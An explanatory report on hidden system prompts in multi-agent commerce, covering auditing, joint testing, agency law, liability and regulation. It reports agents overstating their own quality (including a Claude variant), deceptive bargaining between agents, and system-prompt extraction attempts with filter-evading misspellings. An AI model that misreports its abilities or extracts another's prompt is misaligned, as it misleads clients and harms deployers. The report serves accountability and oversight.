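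A summary could be true and still mislead. The broker might write that its agent compares carriers on price, speed and reliability, and leave out the commission. The retailer would learn more from a signed answer to a specific question, such as whether any instruction favours carriers that pay the broker. A false answer would be a clear misstatement if the prompt were ever revealed.

An independent auditor who reads the prompt would find the line about commission in minutes, along with any condition that triggers it. The auditor could also measure the line's effect by running the agent with and without it, using as many requests as needed. The auditor might miss the line about low duty, because it reads like an ordinary instruction to save clients money. Seeing the danger would take some experience of customs work. An auditor paid by the broker would also have a reason to be less thorough.

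The auditor has to check that the broker has handed over the real prompt. Attestation could prove this, and a two-sample test could give weaker evidence by comparing the auditor's copy with the agent customers use. Customer complaints would help too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

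In an escrow arrangement, the broker deposits each version of its prompt with a third party, which releases it only after an agreed event, such as a customs fine. Software companies have long done this with source code, so that customers can maintain a product if its supplier goes out of business. Escrow lets the arbitrator get the prompt from the third party if the broker loses it or refuses to produce it, which a published commitment alone cannot do.

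Escrow does little to reveal harm that nobody has noticed. After the fine, the arbitrator could open the deposit and find the line about low duty, but the commission alone would never have given the arbitrator a reason to open it. The retailer could ask for the right to have an auditor open one randomly chosen deposit a year, which would also discourage the broker from depositing a false text.

With full access and logs, an investigator can reconstruct a particular job, including the documents the agent read and any instructions from its supplier's template, and may be able to replay it. Rounding differences make an ordinary rerun unreliable, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) feeds the recorded output back into a trusted copy of the model and checks each token separately. If the provider used a known random seed, more than 98% of the tokens match.

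They used the method to detect altered models and settings, not swapped prompts. A filing request written under a different prompt would probably match less well, but this needs testing before anyone relies on it. If the broker rents a closed commercial model, only the model's provider could run the check.

### The joint evaluation gap

Even if all three companies opened their prompts to auditors, their agents could still produce a false declaration together. When each agent is tested alone, the broker's agent chooses a code that seems permissible, and the customs firm's agent correctly files the code it receives. The error appears only when one agent treats another's guess as fact. Reid and colleagues call this the "joint evaluation gap". No single company can test the combined system, because it cannot inspect the other companies' agents or run them in its own test environment.

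They recommend that companies whose agents work together agree to mandatory joint tests in a sealed copy of the working system, with recording equipment and results available to all participants. The retailer, broker and customs firm could send 50 invented shipments through it, including some electric lanterns, and compare the declarations with the correct codes. The companies would discover the error without anyone revealing a prompt.

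Joint tests would be harder to arrange where the companies' interests conflict. Reid and colleagues note that failures such as deceptive bargaining arise only when the agents pursue different goals, and that researchers are still developing ways to test agents from independent companies over long periods. A broker could submit a better-behaved version of its agent for testing than the one it sells. The tests could also reveal secrets. A broker that watched the retailer's agent negotiate a hundred times could probably work out the highest fee the agent would accept. The results hold only for the versions tested, and if each of the three companies used five versions of its prompt in a year, there would be 125 possible combinations.

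If no shared environment exists, or a company doesn't yet know which agents its own will meet, Reid and colleagues suggest that the company simulate a range of plausible counterparties, which could include copies of its own agent. They consider this the weaker option because the results depend on the company's assumptions about how other companies build and configure their agents.

A company may still learn a good deal about its own agent from simulation. The customs firm could build one imitation broker that always picks the lowest duty, another that leaves out product details, and a third that insists the matter is urgent. It would quickly learn that its agent accepts a doubtful code from any of them, and could fix that without knowing the real broker's prompt.

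### Choosing an agent by its own claims

A retailer comparing a dozen brokers' agents is unlikely to test them all, and may rely on their providers' claims. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, shows how such claims can mislead. The study simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, but three weak ones overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest reported scores. Prakash then assigned 100 tasks by each of three methods.

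| How the client chose an agent | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| By the quality each agent claimed | 0.55 |
| By each agent's true quality | 0.95 |

Choosing by claimed quality was worse than choosing at random because it sent every task to an agent with an inflated score, while a random choice gave honest agents some of the work. The result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Prakash tried 36 combinations, and choosing by claimed quality did worse than choosing at random in ten of them, mostly where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated substantially.

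Evidence from real models is limited. Prakash gave ten tasks to three versions of Claude, one of which was told to answer in only one or two sentences but claimed the highest quality. Choosing a version by its claimed quality gave an average score of 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for choosing at random. Choosing the version that was actually best also gave 9.30, so even accurate information brought no gain over chance in this small test.

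Prakash calls the method based on true quality "attested", as if a trusted party had verified each score, but the simulation supplied the correct figures. A real assessor would make mistakes, and its scores would go out of date whenever a company changed its model or prompt. Prakash therefore proposes that each score carry a label naming its source (the agent itself, its past performance, a trusted third party or an outside benchmark) and that clients also consider the score's age.

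Clients would still have to check what a score measured. The broker's agent could earn an excellent, fully verified rating for punctual deliveries and still send every container with a carrier that paid commission.

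## Who is legally answerable when the instructions were secret

A broker that refuses every test and inspection can still be sued, and courts ruled on secret instructions to human agents long before software agents existed. In *Watteau v Fenwick*, an English case of 1893, a man named Humble managed a beerhouse for the brewers who owned it, with his own name over the door. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, but he ordered cigars on credit from Watteau, a supplier who had never heard of the brewers. When Watteau discovered who owned the business, he sued them for the unpaid bill, and they argued that they had forbidden the purchase. They lost because the manager of a beerhouse usually has authority to buy cigars, and a private restriction could not defeat the claim of a supplier who knew nothing about it.

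Such rules exist because, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out, outsiders could not trust agents if a principal could keep the benefits of its agent's deals but reject liability for the harm. The principal can also prevent the problem more easily than outsiders can, since it knows the restriction and can announce it.

### Actual and apparent authority

American courts often consult the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics. The summary is influential but is not legislation. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) describes two kinds of authority, either of which is enough to bind the principal. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority, under section 2.03, if an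 outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal.

A limit in a hidden prompt restricts only actual authority, because the outsider never sees it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* makes the same distinction for customer-service chatbots. A business's scripts set the program's actual authority, while its apparent authority depends on what the business has led customers to believe. Alexi's *Contract Formation*, a legal research note, says that secret instructions "do not alter the reasonableness of the third party's expectation".

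A company that wants to enforce a limit on its agent's authority against outsiders has to show them the limit. Suppose the broker's prompt forbids its agent to accept any job worth more than £3,000 without a manager's approval, but its agent card offers bookings of any size. If the agent accepts a £3,500 job without approval, the broker has to honour the booking, because the retailer relied on the card and had no notice of the limit. The result would probably be different if the card had stated the limit, or if the broker's agent had presented a signed credential that capped its authority at £3,000.

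An agent cannot create apparent authority by its own claims. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, states that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If the broker's agent writes that the retailer has agreed to pay the duty from its account, that message alone does not bind the retailer. The customs firm needs something from the retailer itself. If the retailer never agreed, the customs firm can claim its loss from the broker, because anyone who acts as an agent implicitly guarantees that they have the authority to do so.

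The brewers in *Watteau v Fenwick* were an undisclosed principal. The supplier did not know they existed, so they had represented nothing to him, and apparent authority does not explain the decision. Section 2.06 of the Restatement sets a separate rule for this situation, under which an undisclosed principal cannot rely on instructions that cut its agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have assumed if the principal had been known. Many lawyers think *Watteau* gave the supplier a windfall, because he had expected only Humble to pay. A Canadian appeal court refused to follow it in 1990.

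The rule could matter when an agent card names the firm that hosts an agent but not the business behind it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes an undisclosed principal, whose existence the outsider is unaware of, from an "unidentified" one, whom the outsider knows exists but cannot name. An outsider who knows of no principal can judge only whether the agent itself is able to perform. Unlike a human agent, who may have some money, a program has none.

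All these rules protect outsiders against secret limits. The broker's two troublesome lines were preferences rather than limits, and its agent followed both while doing work it was plainly authorised to do. Agency law therefore makes the broker answerable for the filing request as its own, but does not by itself establish that the request was wrongful.

### Whether software can be an agent in law

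The obvious objection is that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency states that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. The distinction matters because much of agency law works by making the agent liable for disobedience, disloyalty or false claims of authority, and nobody can sue a program or reduce its pay.

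Other writers think the old rules fit the new systems well. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would have to honour contracts that a human agent signed in its name, and the essay argues that faulty software should not change that. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) stresses that human agents need discretion because instructions are nearly always open to interpretation, and that courts have developed rules about how far this discretion extends. AI agents will need discretion too, and similar rules are likely to emerge for them.

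Whether the program is seen as an agent or a tool, an outsider can usually hold the same company answerable. If the program is an agent, the company is answerable as its principal. If it is a tool, its messages are the company's own, as a letter would be, and a secret limit is a reservation the company never communicated. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that principals trying to escape liability typically argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. Neither argument helps a company much if the program was only its instrument.

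The tool view can be harder on the company than the agency view. Suppose the broker's agent offers to ship a container for £1. On the agency view, the retailer has to show that the broker did something to suggest its agent had authority to make such an offer. On the tool view, the broker made the offer itself, and it has to argue that the retailer must have known the price was a mistake.

### Contracts that no person read

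The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. Despite the name, the Act treats an electronic agent as a tool and holds its user responsible for what it does. The drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed rules, but their commentary allows courts to extend the definition to programs that act autonomously.

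Under the Act, the broker therefore cannot disown a booking just because none of its staff saw it. The Act does not specify the effect of a hidden prompt, and it leaves fraud and most kinds of mistake to other law. It does let a person undo an error made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. This protection is for individuals, so the retailer cannot use it when its own agent made the error.

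English judges reached a similar result without a statute in a 2007 case about software that issued insurance policies automatically. The policies bound the insurers, even though they did not know the policies existed, because they had set the criteria in advance and invited brokers to use the software. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) drew on this case in *Quoine v B2C2*.

*Quoine* is the leading case on what a company knows when its program makes the contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After it failed to update part of its system in April 2017, its own program stopped posting prices and the exchange began to close out customers' positions automatically. A program run by B2C2, a trading firm, sold those customers ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. Quoine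 cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that the contracts should therefore not stand. In Singapore, this defence depends on what the other side knew. If the other side actually knew of the mistake, the contract is void. If it did not know but ought to have known, a court may set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. This test was difficult to apply because no person on either side knew about the trades until they were complete.

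The court looked instead to the person who wrote B2C2's program. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* summarises the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer acted to exploit that. Anything the programmer learned between writing the code and the moment of the contract also counts. B2C2's programmer had no such knowledge, and four of the five judges upheld the trades. The fifth, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on seeing the prices.

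The person who wrote an AI agent's prompt seems the closest equivalent of the programmer, and a prompt may reveal its writer's thinking more plainly than code does. If the retailer's prompt told its agent to accept any quote below £20 at once because the broker must have made a typing error, the broker would have excellent evidence of actual knowledge. An instruction to accept any quote below £300 would not be such evidence. If the retailer never produced the prompt, the broker would have to argue from the price alone, which is easier on Lord Mance's approach than on the majority's.

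The majority's approach may not transfer smoothly to non-deterministic systems. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input, and its author could in principle foresee what it would do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when a non-deterministic system makes a contract with no person involved at the time. The employee who wrote the broker's line about low duty may never have thought about lanterns.

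The law of mistake also permits much ordinary secrecy. The Singapore court relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The seller's silence did not release the trainer from the contract, because he was mistaken about the goods and not about what the contract promised. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an employee agreed a settlement using the wrong date for unloading a ship. The other side noticed, said nothing, and kept the benefit of the deal. A hidden instruction to stay silent when the other side misjudges a fact is therefore often lawful between companies bargaining as opponents, but an instruction to state something false is not. Neither case excuses an adviser who has agreed to act for its client.

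### The defence that the machine acted alone

Companies have tried to treat their own chatbots as separate parties. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's advice. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

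A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has since rejected the same defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case, in which a clinic's chatbot allegedly told the public that two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court held the doctors responsible as managing directors, regardless of the data behind the chatbot's answers, but allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court. DLA Piper sees a possible trend towards strict liability for what a chatbot says on its company's website. Both disputes, though, involved statements to the general public. A court might expect a customs firm to check what another company's agent sends it, and might hold the firm partly to blame if it did not.

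A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm the claimant alleges. They can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a chain of three companies, the broker could not blame its agent's autonomy, but it could blame the retailer's vague product sheets or the customs firm's failure to check. A court would need the companies' instructions to weigh these claims.

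The most prominent American ruling of 2026 on AI agents concerned computer access. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a browser with an assistant that could shop on Amazon for its user. After telling Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site, Amazon obtained an injunction in March under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received directions from them, while only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that the assistant was a tool, not a person.

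On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. But the ruling was still in force after a further decision on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The judges declined to "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity's reading of the law, quotes them as saying there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

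The ruling helps the broker only in part. It supports the view that an AI agent is an instrument, but it depends on the user's own browser having made contact. Under A2A, the broker's server contacts the customs firm's server directly, and Ropes & Gray warns that such designs may produce a different result. The ruling also leaves companies free to enforce their terms of service, and it did not involve two companies' agents dealing with each other. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) reported that lawsuits over such chains of agents had not fully arrived.

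### Getting the prompt into court

A claimant normally has to prove its case, but when the instructions were secret, the other side holds the best evidence. In the United States and England, each party to a lawsuit can usually obtain relevant documents from the other, and a system prompt counts as a document. Courts already use chatbot records as evidence. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a dispute over a bonus payment to the sellers of a video-game studio, in which the judge quoted a chief executive's conversations with a chatbot and compared its advice with what he then did. Many courts in continental Europe order much less disclosure, so a claimant's access to the prompt can depend on where the case is heard.

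Disclosure also comes late. A retailer that does not suspect a hidden commission has no reason to sue. The broker may have overwritten the prompt months before anyone complained, since the duty to keep records for a lawsuit generally begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable. The supplier of a rented agent is not a party to the case, so the retailer may need a separate court order to get the supplier's template.

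Courts have long been able to infer that evidence a party fails to produce would have hurt its case. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. When the goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. A court could similarly infer that a broker would have produced its prompt if it had helped its case. But this inference is discretionary, and modern rules restrict it. In US federal courts, a judge may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. A broker that routinely overwrote its prompt every Friday would probably avoid that instruction.

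The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes the consequence of a company's silence much clearer for people who can claim under it. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The directive makes these easier to prove in several steps.

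1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with measures to protect trade secrets.
3. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.
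5. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions, but with them in place, a company could no longer leave the claimant without a case just by keeping its prompt secret.

Most disputes between companies, however, fall outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim compensation for their own injury, though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The damage has to be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), harm to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data not used professionally. A customs fine is a purely financial loss to a business, so the retailer, the broker and the customs firm could not use the directive to recover it and would not get the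 presumption of defect.

Suppose a customs broker's AI agent declares electric lanterns as ornaments, so they skip an inspection that would have found a wiring fault, and one of them burns a customer. The customer's simplest claim is against the lantern's manufacturer, or against the retailer as importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A claim over the broker's agent would be harder to win. A company that develops software for its own use can count as its manufacturer, so a broker that built its agent might be a defendant, but the court would still have to accept that a line in a prompt can make software defective. Even if the broker withheld the prompt and the court presumed a defect, the customer would need to show that the wrong customs code caused the burn.

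The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, with disclosure orders for high-risk AI systems and presumptions for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Companies that sue each other in Europe therefore depend on national rules of evidence.

### Prompts as trade secrets

The broker will probably object that its prompt is a trade secret. Under US federal law, the owner of a trade secret must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and others must not be able to discover it easily by proper means. *Will AI Upend IP?* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) explains that AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Courts have traditionally given less protection to what a user can see in a product than to its hidden design, and a language model may reveal the hidden part if a user asks in the right way.

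In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which provides a medical AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in the United States for trying to extract its system prompt. In its complaint, OpenEvidence quoted inputs that began with an ordinary question about a drug and then asked for the prompt. One contained a misspelling that might get past a filter. OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels". According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway replied that sending questions through a public website was lawful reverse engineering. In its motion to dismiss, Pathway Medical (2025) also argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret.

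No judge decided who was right. OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway in October 2025, after Pathway was bought by Doximity, which OpenEvidence was already suing over similar allegations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that it dropped the case without prejudice so that it could pursue the claims against Doximity instead. A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement that autumn. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that those two companies settled in October 2026. The litigation therefore did not resolve the question raised by Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) of whether a prompt can still be a trade secret if the model reveals it.

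A trade secret gives its owner rights against people who take it improperly, but even if the broker's prompt is a trade secret, that would not generally excuse the broker from producing it as evidence. Judges protect the secret by limiting who may read the document. A court could let the retailer's lawyers and an independent expert see the whole prompt, keep it from the retailer's own staff, and black out the list of carriers if the list had no bearing on the claim.

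For a retailer that wants to see the prompt, seeking a court order is slower but legally much safer than trying to extract it. A retailer that tricked the broker's agent into displaying its instructions could face the claims that OpenEvidence brought, including breach of the terms of use. Sending the agent an ordinary pair of matched test requests carries less of this risk because it reveals only how the agent behaves.

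### Liability for the misdeclared lanterns

The answers vary by country and by contract, but the general position of each company is fairly clear. The table separates the case in which the broker hands over its prompt, including the line about low duty, from the case in which nobody ever sees it. Both cases assume that all three companies kept ordinary logs of their agents' messages.

| Company | If the broker produces the prompt | If nobody produces the prompt |
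|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Can prove that the broker ranked codes by duty without asking | Can still prove that the broker chose the code and did not ask |
| Broker | Owes most of the loss, and may have been reckless | Probably still owes for carelessness; recklessness is hard to prove |
| Customs firm | Can pass much of the loss to the broker, less its own share of fault | Can still show where the code came from, but not that it was a guess |
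| Agent supplier | Little changes, because its own template matters more | The same |
| Model developer | Has a strong defence, since the model followed an instruction | May have to answer a claim that the model chose badly by itself |

The customs authority can hold companies liable without seeing anyone's prompt. The goods arrived in Rotterdam, so the EU's customs code applies. Under the code, whoever lodges a declaration is responsible for its accuracy, and so is a customs representative who lodges it for someone else. The retailer and the customs firm are therefore the most likely targets for the fine and the unpaid duty, though national law sets the penalties. The broker can also owe the duty if it supplied information for the declaration that it knew, or reasonably should have known, was false. A prompt with the line about low duty would be strong evidence of that.

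The retailer's claim over the wrong code probably depends little on the hidden prompt. A company that arranges customs for a client generally has to use reasonable care. The logs show that the broker's agent chose the code without asking what the lanterns were. A careful human broker who was unsure would have asked, so the broker probably failed to use reasonable care, whether or not its agent was following a hidden rule. The broker cannot avoid liability by showing that the model misread its instructions. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal may be liable for its agent's acts even when the agent deviates from the principal's orders. The retailer's own conduct could still reduce its damages, because its product sheets did not mention bulbs and its agent may have been pressing for the lowest cost.

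The commission raises a separate claim, against the broker as a company. A company can be an agent whether or not software can, so if the broker undertook to act for the retailer, it owed the retailer a duty of loyalty. Under the Restatement, an agent may not take a material benefit from an outsider in connection with its principal's business unless the principal agrees after the agent discloses the relevant facts. English law generally lets the principal claim the secret commission itself. For a year's 20 containers, that would be £3,000, more than the retailer overpaid.

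The retailer would only have to prove the payments, which the carrier's accounts or the broker's bank records could show. It would not have to prove that the prompt steered the bookings. But the broker may deny that it owed the retailer any loyalty. The UK Supreme Court accepted such a denial in August 2025, when it held that car dealers who arranged loans for buyers were pursuing their own interests in the sale and had not undertaken to act for the buyers. A broker that called itself an independent seller of transport could make the same argument, but one that promised to find the best carrier for each client would struggle to do so.

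The customs firm has to answer for its own work before it can blame the broker. If the firm counts as a subagent in law, the broker is also responsible to the retailer for the firm's work, so the retailer can sue the broker for the whole loss and leave the broker and the customs firm to settle liability between themselves. That dispute depends largely on how the filing request was worded. If the request said the lanterns were ornaments, that statement was false, and the customs firm can claim that it relied on it. A bare order to file under a particular code is less clearly a statement of fact, although a court might find one implied.

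If the broker's statement led the customs firm to take on the job, the firm has an advantage under English law because the Misrepresentation Act 1967 requires the broker to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said. Withholding the prompt would deprive the broker of the best evidence of how its agent reached the code, but producing it would reveal the line about low duty, which suggests that the code was a guess. To establish fraud, however, the customs firm would have to prove that the broker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and it would be unlikely to succeed without the prompt.

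The customs firm chose to use the agent, so it cannot excuse itself to the retailer by blaming the line about trade clients' codes in the agent supplier's template. It may have a claim against the supplier under their contract. The retailer has no contract with the supplier, and without one, courts in England and the United States are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. A theory from employment law might eventually make the supplier liable to more people. An American court has let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells recruitment software, on the basis that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. If the supplier's template is never revealed, the customs firm will appear to have accepted the code by its own decision, and may bear a share of the loss that the supplier should bear.

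The model's developer is the least likely to pay. It had no dealings with the retailer, and a general-purpose model that follows a lawful business preference has done roughly what its developer promised. That defence weakens if the broker discloses a prompt that doesn't mention duty, because the model may then have favoured the cheaper code unprompted. It also weakens if the broker discloses nothing and blames the model. In California, the broker could not argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously, but it could try to prove that a flaw in the model caused the error. It would need to test the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn before the trial.

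## Contracts, platform rules and regulation

A court can order the broker to produce its prompt only if the broker still has it. The retailer could have required the broker, in their contract, to keep every version of the prompt. Whether anyone can impose such a duty depends on how the companies came to work together.

### Who can set the rules

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, which they negotiate or take from a platform operator. In open environments, no central body governs the agents, so each company distrusts unknown agents by default, and contains and verifies every interaction with them.

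| Tier | Who can make rules about hidden prompts | What they can require | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation that governs the agents | Approval and dated copies of every prompt | A rented agent's template, unless the supplier agrees |
| Federated governance | The member organisations or the platform operator | Record-keeping, disclosure, inspection and joint tests as conditions of taking part | The prompts of outsiders that members' agents deal with |
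| Open environments | Each company, for its own agent | Proof before it deals with another agent | The prompt of any counterparty that refuses |

The lantern shipment spans more than one tier. The retailer and the broker have a contract, so they could agree on rules for their agents. But if the broker's agent found the customs firm that morning through its agent card, those two companies may share nothing except the A2A protocol. Courts and regulators still have power over both, if someone can work out which companies were involved.

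Companies can also misjudge which tier they are in. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers is no longer under singular governance as soon as a customer sends an AI agent to use it.

A federation exercises control through an agreement that binds the organisations and through infrastructure that carries the agents' messages and can reject those that break the rules. It needs both because two companies can fill in the same form and understand its fields differently. Reid and colleagues give the examples of fields labelled "deadline" and "authorised". In the lantern case, the broker's agent may have entered the customs code as a best guess, while the customs firm's agent took it as a classification the importer had confirmed. The agreement could define the field as a code that the importer has confirmed, and the infrastructure could reject any filing request that lacked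 the confirmation, without anyone needing to read the broker's prompt.

### Terms for a contract between two deploying organisations

In plain words, the retailer and the broker could agree to the following terms.

1. Each company keeps a dated copy of every instruction it gives its agent, and of the stored notes and documents the agent used, for three years after the job. It records which version was running during each task.
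2. Each company warns the other before it changes its agent's instructions in a way that affects how the agent chooses suppliers, classifies goods, makes statements to authorities or spends the other's money. It does not have to reveal the wording.
3. The broker states whether it receives any payment or other benefit that depends on what its agent recommends or books. It may keep the rates and the names of the payers to itself.
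4. After a fine, a loss of more than £500 or a credible allegation of dishonesty, an independent inspector may read the relevant prompts and logs within ten working days. The inspector answers the questions in dispute and keeps everything else confidential.
5. If a company cannot produce a version it had promised to keep, the arbitrator presumes that the missing text contained the instruction the other side alleges, unless the company proves otherwise.
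6. A named arbitrator decides disputes. Each company requires its subcontractors to accept these terms and the same arbitrator.

The record-keeping term requires little storage for the prompts themselves. If a 20-kilobyte prompt changed every day for three years, all its versions would take up about 22 megabytes. The EU's customs code also requires traders to keep their records for at least three years. Stored notes and retrieved documents take more space and may contain personal data, so the companies might keep only those that the agent used in a particular job.

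The requirement to warn about changes is harder to enforce, because the broker decides which changes count. It might honestly regard a new sentence about saving clients money as trivial. The dated copies let an inspector check that judgement later, but they do not help the retailer on the day of the change. The broker also cannot warn anyone about a change that its supplier or the model's developer makes without telling it, so its contracts with them need to require the same warning.

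The term on payments would have helped most with the commission, because the retailer would have known to compare prices before the first booking. The term would need to cover more than instructions in the prompt. Otherwise, the broker could delete the line about commission and have its search tool list the paying carriers first, and the retailer would still overpay.

Term 5 replaces the uncertain inference a court may draw from missing evidence with a presumption both companies agreed to in advance. The presumption is harsh on an honest company that loses a file, so the company can rebut it.

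The last term is there because arbitration depends on consent. Without a common arbitrator, the retailer might pursue the broker and the broker might pursue the customs firm in separate proceedings, with different evidence and perhaps inconsistent results. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agreement also specify standards of evidence and a cancellation period for high-value commitments, since a company cannot reverse an action on its own once it has crossed into another organisation. The lanterns spent weeks at sea, so a day's pause before filing would have done almost no harm, and the retailer could have used it to object to the word "ornaments".

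All of this assumes the retailer can get these terms. A retailer that ships 20 containers a year will probably have to accept a large broker's standard contract. A trade association could write model terms for its members, as many already do for freight. Even then, the retailer would have only a promise. It would still need attestation or the tests in earlier sections to find out whether the prompt the broker kept on file was the one the broker's agent used.

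### Marketplaces and payment networks

A marketplace operator can impose terms on thousands of companies without negotiating with any of them. The terms large operators introduced in 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned access and identity. eBay's user agreement of February 2026 barred agents from placing orders without human review unless eBay had given permission. Amazon's seller terms of March 2026 required agents to identify themselves as automated and to stop when Amazon told them to.

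Payment networks have concentrated on proving that an agent is genuine. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests so that a merchant can check that Visa recognises it. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from the same year, registers and verifies agents before they can make payments. These measures help a merchant tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's program, and neither involves reading the agent's prompt.

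An operator could go further by requiring every agent card to state whether the provider earns commission, removing providers that answer falsely, and publishing each agent's record of complaints. Reid and colleagues point out that such a reputation system needs persistent identities, because otherwise a provider with a bad record can return under a new name. But an operator may not be a neutral judge of commissions if it earns money from the same sellers, for example by charging them for a higher place in its listings.

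### What British regulators have said

Four British regulators share responsibility for digital services and work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers competition and consumer protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers financial services, the Information Commission (ICO) covers personal data, and Ofcom covers communications. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will cooperate. The DRCF (2026) told ministers in a joint letter of 16 November what its members expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

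The forum came closer to addressing the broker's commission in *The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, March 2026), which it describes as a basis for debate, not policy. The paper says that agents may advance their deployers' objectives and may be "shaped by undisclosed partnerships or business models", and suggests that disclosure might help consumers. It also accepts that limited transparency in multi-agent systems can make it harder to establish who is responsible. It suggests mapping these systems and possibly using "transparency agents".

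The first large test came on 24 November, when Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in the UK. In a statement the same day, the CMA (2026) said that a supplier's description of an agent must match how the agent works and must not omit key information. It also said that the terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already changed its terms after discussions with the regulator.

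This principle applies to a hidden prompt indirectly. If a company advertised that its agent finds the best deal while the prompt favoured sellers that paid commission, the advertisement would be misleading. The regulator's guidance on agents also focuses on outcomes. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the regulator expects people to review an agent's performance regularly and to correct its workflows promptly if it breaks the rules. The company may have to rewrite its prompt but does not have to show it to customers. The CMA was also addressing consumer protection, so the lantern retailer, as a business, could not rely on these rules against the broker.

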